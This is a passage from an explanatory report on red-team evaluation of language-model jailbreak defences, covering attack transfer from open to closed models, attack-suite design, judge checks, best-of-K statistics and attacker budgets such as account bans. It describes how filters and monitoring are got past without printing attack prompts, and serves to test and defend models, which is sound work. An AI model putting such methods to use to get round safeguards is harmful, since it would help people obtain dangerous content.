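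One such test suggests that part of the lesson from the 12 defences carries over. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Davies works, reports an automated adaptive attack that found universal jailbreaks against deployed filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the attack took months to develop, and the OpenAI tests used accounts exempt from bans. UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned, and both companies have since added measures against the attack.

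Adaptive attacks can therefore get past deployed filters, but that doesn't mean a 90% success rate applies to a whole product. Patience may be all an attacker needs to beat filters that check one exchange at a time, while monitoring across many exchanges can stop the search for a working prompt before it succeeds.

### Transfer from open to closed models

Outsiders who want to use gradient search against a closed model usually run the search on an open-weight model and transfer the resulting attack. They can also transfer attacks written in ordinary language, which saves queries and avoids alerting the closed model's developer during the search. In both cases, the attack is static by the time it reaches the target.

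A successful transfer is strong evidence of a weakness, because the attack worked without being tuned to the target. A failed transfer is much harder to interpret, because the target may be robust, the attack may have been weak to begin with, or the source model may have been a poor substitute for the target.

Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this route with gradient-based attacks, using the open-weight Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed target. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 15% after ten queries. It rose quickly, then levelled off, so further steps on the source model added little.

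The paper gives the source model for this result as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its description of the set-up but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results. Gradient search succeeded on 99% of requests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so if that was the source, about 15% of the working attacks would have carried over. It succeeded on only 52% on Tulu3-8B-DPO, so if that was the source, as many as 29% could have carried over. The two models also differ in size and family. Until the researchers clarify which one they used, the 15% result is a reasonable example of weak transfer but a poor basis for estimating how well attacks transfer between particular models.

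The 15% also doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is safe. The paper reports no direct attacks on that model, but refinement by an attacker model succeeded on 98% of requests against the smaller Qwen3-4B. If Qwen3-8B behaves similarly, the transferred attacks missed most of the successful attacks that a direct search would find.

*ContextualJailbreak* reports both transferred and direct attacks on gpt-oss-120B. Attacks that had succeeded on three other open-weight models worked between 2% and 24% of the time, while searching directly against gpt-oss-120B succeeded on 90% of requests. The direct search had up to 100 tries per request, so adapting the attacks to the target doesn't explain the whole gap. The results still show how far a transfer test can understate what a determined attacker could do.

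How well attacks transfer between two models also depends on the direction. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but attacks going the other way worked only 2% of the time. Model size can't explain the whole pattern, because attacks from Llama 3.1 70B worked 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B and only 8% on gpt-oss-20B.

#### Why the source model matters

Angell and colleagues studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight models, using 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether both treated the same harmless prompts as closely related. A strong attack on one model better predicted success on another when the two were similar, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. They then trained some source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests. Attacks developed on these imitations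 transferred to the target better than attacks developed on the original source models, even though the target hadn't changed. If an attack from an original source model had failed on the target, the failure would therefore have reflected the choice of source more than the target's resistance.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests why some attacks work less well on a target model than on the source model used to create them. A string generated using the source model's gradients can work by drawing that model's attention away from the harmful words. In one example, the string accounted for 63% of the measured importance on the source but only 35% on the target, so the target could focus more on the request.

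An attack can also fit the model it was developed on too closely. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and found that those chosen for the highest scores on that model transferred less well than another set. Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks transfer better, but they measured strength by how reliably each jailbreak in a fixed collection worked, whereas *JailBound* optimised its attacks for one model. An attack that works reliably may exploit a weakness many models share, while a heavily optimised one may exploit a quirk of the model it was developed on.

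The choice of source model could also change how closed models rank. When *ContextualJailbreak* sent 40 of its most successful attacks on gpt-oss-120B to closed models, 70% worked on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper credits Anthropic's safety training. But *JailBound*, starting from a Qwen model, found the lowest transfer rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and a middling rate for Gemini. OpenAI's models looked weak only when the source was another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, but the attacks and model versions also differed, so the source may not be the whole explanation. Claude's low rates in both tests are better evidence of resistance than either result alone, though neither paper ran its search directly against Claude.

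A transfer test needs a plain-request baseline too. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed attack images on a model with 7 billion parameters and tried them on much larger closed models. GPT-5's ASR was 24% without an attack and 26% with the paper's best method, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. The images added almost nothing for GPT-5 and apparently got in the way for Claude, but the attacked rates alone could suggest that they worked on about a fifth to a quarter of requests. The researchers suspect the images transferred poorly because the source model was so much smaller than the targets, but they lacked the resources to test a source as large as the closed models.

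### Which attacks suit which target

The hospital's planned test uses ten published attacks with one answer to each, so it is entirely static. That fits its stated attacker, a visitor who copies jailbreaks from the internet. If the hospital also worries about visitors who keep trying and learn from the refusals, it should add attacker-model refinement, which runs on both assistants. Gradient search would mainly help the hospital understand the open model, since the hospital can't run it on the closed service.

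In the table below, a closed bare model is one whose developer has switched off the surrounding filters and monitoring, usually by agreement with the tester. A closed product still has all of them.

| Family | Open-weight model | Closed bare model | Closed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Run first, as the baseline | Run first, as the baseline | Run first, and record filter blocks separately |
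| Resampling | Suitable; the tester controls the randomness | Suitable if the answers vary | Suitable, but repeated requests may trigger monitoring |
| Rewording and disguise | Suitable | Suitable; tests the model's own training | Suitable; tests the filters and the model together |
| Long-context examples | Suitable, including invented replies | Suitable if the interface accepts enough text; invented replies need control of the history | Often limited to what fits in one message |
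| Multi-turn escalation | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable; watch for a fallback model or a block partway through |
| Attacker-model refinement | Suitable; the main text-based adaptive test | Suitable, with permission for repeated tries | Suitable, but a ban may end the search, which is itself a result |
| Gradient search | Suitable; add a text-based search in case it gets stuck | Only with the developer's help | Not available to outsiders |
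| Transfer | Seldom needed, because the tester can search directly | Useful when internal access is unavailable | Useful for finding weaknesses; a failure says little about safety |

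## Assembling an attack suite and checking its strength

The ten published attacks in the hospital's plan might all exploit the same weakness. If the closed service were protected against that weakness, it would pass all ten, and the hospital would learn little more than it would from one attack. The tester therefore has to choose attacks that exploit different weaknesses, then check that together they are strong enough to expose a weak model.

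### Choosing the attacks

The attacker named in the claim determines which attacks belong in the suite. The hospital's attacker is a visitor with a browser, so the hospital's suite should leave out attacks that require writing the standing instructions or the assistant's earlier replies. FAR.AI's collection includes both kinds, which suits an attacker who pays for a developer's API.

Every suite needs the plain requests as a baseline, tried at least as many times as the attacks. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 plain requests to each model ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Fable's zero is not evidence about the model's own training, because Anthropic's interface rejected every plain request before the model could reply.

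The tester should then group the candidate attacks by the weakness they exploit. Some hide the request from a filter, while others give the model a reason to comply. Trying a few attacks from each group will reveal more than trying many from one. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said that many possible combinations of techniques just double up on the same idea, and that his team's expert does better than random search partly by avoiding those combinations.

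At least one attack should be adaptive, and attacker-model refinement is the practical choice for most suites because it runs on every target. If running it on every request costs too much, the tester can use a random sample. For a sample of 40 of the hospital's 200 requests, the margin of error could be as wide as 15 percentage points either way, which is still narrow enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 60% one.

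#### A common core and a tuned part

The suite needs a core set of attacks that is identical for every target and another set tuned to each target. The tester should report the two sets of results separately because they measure different things.

In the hospital's test, ten published attacks succeeded on 10 of 200 requests to the open model with filters and 12 of 200 to the closed service. Suppose the tester spends two days tuning attacks to each assistant, using separate requests so that the attacks aren't fitted to the ones used for scoring. The tuned attacks succeed on 50 of the 200 requests to the open model and 22 of the 200 to the closed service. The two assistants are about equally resistant to copied jailbreaks, but the open one is much more vulnerable to an attacker who spends time tuning attacks to it.

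A single combined figure would hide this and would also depend on how the tester divided the work. If the tester had spent all four days on the open model, its higher success rate would partly reflect the extra effort.

#### Holding some attacks back

Once a tester sends an attack to a closed service, the developer can see it and may block it. An attack that the tester has never sent or published gives a fairer test of the service's next version.

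A held-back attack is most informative when paired with a used attack that relies on the same idea. Suppose the hospital's tester writes two such attacks in different words and uses only one of them this year. After the service's next update, the used attack succeeds on none of the 200 requests, while the held-back one succeeds on 9. The developer has probably blocked the used attack's wording without fixing the weakness both attacks exploit. The held-back attack might also have been stronger all along, which the tester can check by running both on an open model.

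FAR.AI held some attacks back from its leaderboard, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It also gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their security. Sharing the report was responsible, but if a later edition reuses the same attacks, better scores may partly reflect patches for them.

### Why a borrowed suite is often too weak

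Reusing attacks from earlier studies saves work, but developers also read those studies and patch the exact texts that circulate widely. An old attack can therefore stop working even though the weakness behind it remains. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they took mechanisms from public sources and wrote their own version of most attacks. A tester who runs the original texts may mostly be measuring how well the developer has kept up with published attacks.

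The original texts are still appropriate for the hospital, because its attacker copies jailbreaks from the internet. The tester should collect these texts shortly before the test and draw conclusions only about copied jailbreaks.

If researchers choose attacks by testing them on a small open model with light safety tuning, they have no evidence that the attacks they keep can break a stronger model. They may also discard good attacks, because a small model may fail to understand an elaborately disguised request that a frontier model might easily understand and comply with.

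Gradient-based attacks developed on open models also transfer less well to closed models than they used to, though they still work, Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution. Developers' training methods have diverged, he said, so it is harder to find an open model that resembles the target. A suite for frontier models therefore needs trial runs on a frontier model, or at least on a recent large one.

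### FAR.AI's leaderboard study

Timm and colleagues built a large static suite for the July 2026 study behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. They began with 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that support it, 17 ways of transforming its text or format, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a sample.

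They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand, based on what tends to work. Both pools were spread roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies, which kept the expert from refining one favourite strategy. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

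| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200, if one exists |

The expert pool was half the size of the random pool, so comparing raw counts understates the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains at once.

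#### Staged sampling

Running 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team used three stages to avoid wasting most of them on combinations with no chance of reaching 75%.

In the first stage, they tried every combination on eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 attempts, and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests in the same domain, and ran the full 72 only with those that succeeded on at least half. They made each decision separately for each model and domain, so they could drop a combination for biology and keep it for cyber.

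A first stage this small works because it only has to remove the weak combinations. If the requests are independent, a combination with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight. One with a true rate of 20% has about a 6% chance, and the second stage would almost certainly remove any that passed. The first stage also removes about 3% of borderline universal jailbreaks.

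#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the 63 found on Grok 4.5 may include many slight variations on one idea.

Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. In simplified form, it is

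cost = price per answer × answers per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

This attacker also screens each combination on eight requests, then tests the ones that pass on 103. With 103 requests, the attacker can reliably tell a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

Suppose each answer costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 answers per combination. Finding a universal one takes 50 combinations on average, or 875 answers, which cost about $44. Without the screen, the same 50 combinations would take 5,150 answers and cost about $258. In the study, skipping the screen raised the estimated cost for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719.

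The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. The team measured the overlap between two combinations as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block common to all combinations. For *n* equally strong jailbreaks with an average overlap of *r*, the factor works out at

1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

The factor is 1 for ten jailbreaks with nothing in common and 10 for ten identical ones. If each pair shares half its building blocks, the factor is 5.5, which would raise the $44 to about $241.

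This correction is debatable, because someone searching the same pool at random would find the first working jailbreak just as soon whether or not the others resembled it. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of techniques, who might not have the one idea that works. It also matters to the developer, who may be able to stop ten near-duplicates with one fix.

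The choice of estimate can change which domain looks weakest. By simple average, cyber was the cheapest domain to break on Grok 4.5, at $24. In the second estimate it cost $206, more than any of the other three domains in which the team found jailbreaks. Near-duplicates may partly explain this, though the two estimates also differ in other ways. The ranking of the models was much more stable. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the team varied the universal threshold between 60% and 90%.

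The $14,200 is a statistical bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. In a space of 100 million, up to 300,000 combinations could still work. The study also gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, even though the formula uses each model's own price. The figure therefore describes the limit of this search better than it describes the price of breaking a particular model.

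#### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

For the two models that broke, Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the random and expert combinations in each of the five domains. The ten pairs of averages had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the ten model-domain pairs in exactly the same order. The team concludes that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover a different kind of weakness.

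That is encouraging for testers without an expert, who could use random combinations to find out which domains need attention. But the correlation is very uncertain because it is based on ten results, five from each model. Even if the results were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.98, and results from the same model aren't independent.

Both pools also used the same building blocks, spread over the same core strategies, so some agreement was likely. A high correlation between the pools can't show that the building blocks cover every important weakness. It also doesn't mean that the two methods measure the same level of risk, because a rank correlation doesn't account for size. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, a combination from the expert was about 26 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak as a random one. The correlation leaves out Claude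 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no evidence that random search would find the same weak points in them as an expert would.

#### How the team checked its judge

A response counted as harmful only if it passed three automated checks, all using GPT-5.4 mini. It had to comply with the request, stay on the attacker's topic and contain at least half of the harmful content listed for that request. FAR.AI red team members, who were not specialists in the weapons concerned, then labelled 600 responses by hand.

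| Model that wrote the responses | Harmless responses marked harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 | 37 of 161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 21 of 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | None in the sample |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | None in the sample |

The judge produced few false positives, so the many jailbreaks recorded on Grok and Gemini are credible. The zeros are less certain, because the check can't show how well the judge would recognise a harmful answer from a Claude or GPT model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four headline models in the check, and the responses from Claude and GPT models included no confirmed successes.

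The labellers at first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as harmful, and the judge had flagged none of them. Reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts later changed all five to harmless. These changes may well have been right, but the reviewers re-examined only the responses on which the judge and the labeller had disagreed, so the review could raise agreement between them but not lower it. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%.

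The judge missed 24% of the harmful responses overall, which makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If it missed the same share for every attack, a perfect attack would score about 55 out of 72, just above the 54 required. In biology it missed 33%, and at that rate a perfect attack would score 48 and fail.

This could help explain why the team found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because ten expert combinations reached the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. The strongest attacks may produce clearer answers, which the judge misses less often. Both services also have real defences in biology, since they blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered.

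#### What the study left out

The suite has a common core but no tuned part, since the expert didn't adapt the combinations to any model. It also has no adaptive attacks, which matters most for the two models that passed. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that, with enough effort, people can still find a universal jailbreak for any of these models. According to the episode's notes, this takes a determined expert weeks against OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

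The first leaderboard covers only closed models. FAR.AI also tests leading open-weight models and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, but it is excluding them until it has developed a fair standard.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard reflects these limits. Developers meet it by using reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these static attacks reliably produces help with the weapons or cyberattacks it covers. A pass therefore rules out only attacks of this kind, at roughly this level of effort.

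### Checking that the suite is strong enough

Before trusting a low success rate, the tester should confirm that the suite can break a model with weak safety tuning. That model should refuse most plain requests but be known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks. An abliterated copy is unsuitable because it has few or no refusals for the attacks to overcome.

In FAR.AI's study, Grok 4.5 in effect served as a check that the attack suite worked. It answered only 4% of the plain requests, even with ten tries each, yet hundreds of combinations broke it. This shows that the suite could overcome refusals, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't come from a set-up that never worked. The suite may still have been too weak for those two models.

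#### What each attack adds

A suite can look larger than it is when its attacks succeed on the same requests, so the tester should also work out what each attack adds. In the hospital's first run, ten attacks together succeeded on 60 of 200 requests to the open model without filters. Suppose attack A succeeded on 40 of them. Attack B succeeded on 38, but A had already broken 36 of those, so B added only two. Attack C succeeded on just 12, but nine were new, so it added more to the suite than B did.

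The order of counting matters because A would have looked nearly redundant if the tester had started with B. Removing one attack at a time can also understate what A and B contribute. Dropping either alone might lose only a handful of requests, while dropping both could lose as many as 39. It's safer to treat A and B as one family and remove them together.

For attacks made of several parts, a random pool can show which parts raise the success rate. Timm and colleagues had varied the building blocks independently, so they could compare the success rates of random combinations with and without a given block. The five blocks that the expert favoured most strongly all raised the success rate. Five that appeared in the random pool but not in the expert's made almost no difference or lowered it. The expert's hand-picked pool still found more jailbreaks than the random one.

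#### Whether one family decides the ranking

The last check is to leave out one family of attacks at a time and see whether the models' ranking changes. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), from Qatar Computing Research Institute, shows how much this can matter. It tested more than 120 models for safety, security and privacy. Its jailbreak score, where higher is safer, is the average of three tests. One uses fixed jailbreaks, another uses encoded requests, and the third, PAIR, uses an attacker model to refine the prompts.

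The model listed as Grok 4 scored 97 on the fixed jailbreaks and nearly 100 on the encoded requests, but only 23 on PAIR. A tester who ran only the two static tests would have thought it was almost unbreakable.

The table below recalculates the average with each test left out in turn. It uses the models' full names because several labels in the study are misleading. "Grok 4" was Grok 4 Fast, "GPT-5" was GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" was Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested these smaller, cheaper versions in late 2025, so the scores don't describe the companies' best models at that time or in late 2026.

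| Model | All three tests | Without PAIR | Without encoded requests | Without fixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 97.8 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.1 | 98.1 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 73.2 | 98.2 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 56.3 |
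| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4 | 95.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

With all three tests, GPT-5 mini leads Grok 4 Fast by 17 points. Without PAIR, the adaptive test, Grok 4 Fast moves slightly ahead and four of the closed models score within two points of each other, so PAIR accounts for nearly all the difference between them. Removing the encoded requests also changes the order, moving Claude 3.5 Haiku above both Grok models.

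Deniz and colleagues found that a model's results on its best and worst attack categories differed by an average of 47 points within a single jailbreak test. Testers should therefore publish the result for each category alongside the average, which depends on how many attacks from each category are in the suite.

Qwen3.5-27B stays at or near the top whichever test is left out, but its high rank still needs explaining. Five open Qwen3.5 models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, scored higher than every closed model in the study. The 2-billion-parameter version scored only 63, compared with 99 for the 4-billion one. Such a large jump between neighbouring sizes is a good reason to read the answers before concluding that the models are unusually robust.

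Several things could have inflated the scores. All three tests draw on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse those exact requests. Each model also had a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, so a model that reasons at length could run out before giving any harmful details, and a judge might count that as a pass. Qwen3.5-27B may also simply be very cautious. It answered only 43% of one set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 81%.

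The tester can't detect any of these problems by dropping a family of attacks, because the problems would affect all three tests. To detect them, the tester would need to rerun a sample with unpublished requests and a much higher length limit, and check whether the lead remains.

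## Setting the attacker's budget

A success rate means little unless the tester says how much effort each attack was allowed. Two models may both give harmful answers to 20% of requests on the first try, but one may do so for most requests by the hundredth try, while the other may stay at 20% however often the attacker asks.

### One try and many tries

The one-shot rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds with a single answer. The best-of-K rate is the share on which it succeeds with at least one of K answers.

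Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding each time someone sends it with a particular request. It fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, it fails K times in a row with a chance of (1 − *p*)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the attack itself is no better.

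The formula applies to one request at a time, and applying it to an average over many requests can give a badly wrong answer. Consider two invented models that both fail on 2% of single tries:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every request has a 2% chance of success | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| B: 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If 1,000 people each send one randomly chosen request once, either model will give about 20 harmful answers. But one person who keeps trying a particular request will probably get an answer from model A within 100 tries, while repetition won't help at all with model B. One-shot rates are therefore better for estimating harm from many casual users, and best-of-K rates are better for estimating harm from persistent attackers.

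*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a request as a success only if all K tries succeed. With ten tries, the success rate under this rule is practically zero for model A and still 2% for model B. The rule suits a tester who wants to know whether an attack works reliably.

Real models fall between A and B, and changing a model's settings can move it from one towards the other. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness, while the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success.

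### Every attack has to beat asking again

Comparisons between attacks can easily mislead when the methods get unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed one such comparison, a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another on Llama 2 13B and concluded that the first was more effective. The first method sent the request undisguised and collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. The second method, gradient search, refined its attack text for 500 steps and then got a single answer.

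With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so we can't tell from the two percentages which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by giving gradient search 392 tries too, using the texts from its successive steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most reached less than 60%. The study's baseline for the plain requests was 31%, but with only one answer per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at high randomness, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests.

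The best jailbreak's lead over plain requests therefore shrinks from 57 percentage points to about 5. The second figure is approximate because the two studies used different judges. The plain requests may also have succeeded so often partly because many weren't clearly harmful. Even so, an attack that reaches 60% with 50 tries is of little use if repeating the plain request might reach 83%.

Repeated sampling can succeed without high randomness. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B at the default randomness of a popular program for running open models. None succeeded with a single answer, but with 100 answers each, half succeeded according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

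A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers that contained no refusal. More tries give a judge more chances to wrongly count an answer as a success. If a judge marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, then after 100 independent answers per request it will count about 63% of requests as jailbroken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A tester who reports a best-of-100 rate should therefore check by hand the answers that were counted as successes.

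An attack must therefore beat the plain request, resampled with the same budget and at the same settings. The hospital tried ten published attacks once each on 200 requests to the open model without filters. At least one attack succeeded on 60 of the requests, compared with 6 for a single try of the plain request. Suppose ten plain tries succeed on 18 requests. Then 12 of the attacks' 54 extra successes come from asking more often, and 42 come from the disguises.

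Resampling does nothing if the target returns the same answer every time, which can happen when the tester turns randomness off or a service reuses stored replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of tries. Its own experiments gave a median of 0.97 to 1.00. A value of 0.1 would mean 100 recorded tries contained only about ten different answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher baseline that makes small random changes to the request on every try, which also avoids this problem.

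### Estimating the rate for more tries

A tester who has stored 100 answers per request doesn't need a new experiment to find the best-of-10 rate. If *c* of the *M* stored answers to a request are successes, the chance that a random K of them include at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *c*, K) / C(*M*, K),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 answers, the chance for ten tries is 19%. Averaging this over all requests gives the best-of-10 rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* pairs it with the expected number of tries before the first success, (*M* + 1)/(*c* + 1), which here is about 34.

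Estimating the success rate for more tries than there are stored answers is harder. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for K tries tends to underestimate what a larger budget would achieve. For example, a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated chance of zero for any K, although its real chance per try might be 1 in 500.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how the chance of success per try varies across all the requests, including those that haven't succeeded yet. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after K tries shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α) when K is large. The more requests have a chance close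 to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the success rate climbs.

Suppose 40% of requests have not produced a jailbreak after 100 tries and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in tries then halves that share, to 20% after 1,000 tries and 10% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests on which an attacker would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two judges and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method. They also estimated how many tries an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases, they predicted 466 tries when the actual number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

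That is accurate enough for planning a test. But the fitted curve always approaches 100% as tries increase, because it gives every request some chance of success, so it would be wrong for a model like B, which never answers most requests. The study also doesn't show that the curve holds beyond 1,000 tries. Testers should label any estimate past that point as an extrapolation and avoid going much further than the data.

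Feng and colleagues trace this work back to 2021, when researchers testing code-writing models used the same counting formula as above to calculate the chance that at least one of several attempts would work. In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that the success rate rose in a regular pattern as an attacker sent more copies of a request with randomly altered letters. The 2026 study found a similar pattern, although the models had changed.

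### Which unit to count

The right unit for an attacker's budget depends on what limits the attacker. Tries are easy to count, but they don't all take the same amount of computation. One try of a fixed disguise requires one answer from the target, while one step of gradient search may involve running the target more than a hundred times.

| Unit | Suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Closed products, where each message costs money and risks detection | Work done on the attacker's own machines |
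| Computation | Open-weight models, which the attacker has to run | Skill, and the risk of detection |
| Money | Comparisons between open and closed targets | Changes in prices, and free or stolen access |
| Expert time | The strongest closed products, where cheap automated attacks fail | Differences in skill, luck and prior knowledge |

Outsiders usually can't calculate how much computation a closed model uses to answer because they don't know how large the model is. They can record how many queries they made and what they paid, as FAR.AI did, or how many hours their experts spent, as the UK AI Security Institute did.

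Account bans also limit the number of queries. If a service bans an account after 20 suspicious messages and each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker with one account has an 18% chance of at least one success. Reaching 60% takes about 90 tries, or five accounts. Testers who use an account exempt from bans should report how many tries each success took, so that readers can work out what a ban would have prevented.

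*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* simulates people who start harmful projects at random times. Each person's chance of success grows with the time they spend, and safeguards slow that growth. When someone releases a universal jailbreak, people already working on a project keep their progress and continue as if the safeguards were gone. In such a simulation, the harm depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working.

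### Cost curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count includes the operations used to run the target, the judge and any attacker model. It doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone who knows the hardware and its rental price can convert it into hours or money.

By this measure, the attacks differ greatly. Each step with a fixed template, which disguises the request, takes one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge. Attacker-model refinement adds a call to the attacker model. Each step of gradient search takes an answer and a verdict too, but it also tests 128 candidate changes to the text and calculates a gradient, which the study counts as three more runs of the target.

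The researchers set limits of one to ten steps for each attack and stop work on a request as soon as the attack succeeds. For each limit, they plot the share of requests that succeed against the average computation spent per request. The "computation to reach 50% success" is that average at the smallest limit at which at least half the requests succeed.

For example, an attack might use 2 units per step and be run on four requests for up to three steps each. One request succeeds at step 1, another at step 3, and the other two never do. The attack uses 2 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 20 units, or 5 per request, and reaches a 50% success rate. The curve shows this average per request, which is half the 10 units used per successful jailbreak. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the study reports the units needed as infinite, which means only that ten steps weren't enough.

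An attack's results also depend on how it divides its budget between refining the attack text and sampling answers from the target. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that one refinement step can take up to 100 times as much computation as sampling one more answer. Sampling 100 to 200 answers and refining less could match the harm from the usual approach with as little as a hundredth of the computation. A test that samples only one answer from a heavily refined text may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same resources. The ranking of models by robustness also changed when the attacks sampled more answers.

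### Is a larger model harder to break?

Ehghaghi and colleagues used their curves to compare open-weight Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The table gives compute in trillions of operations per request.

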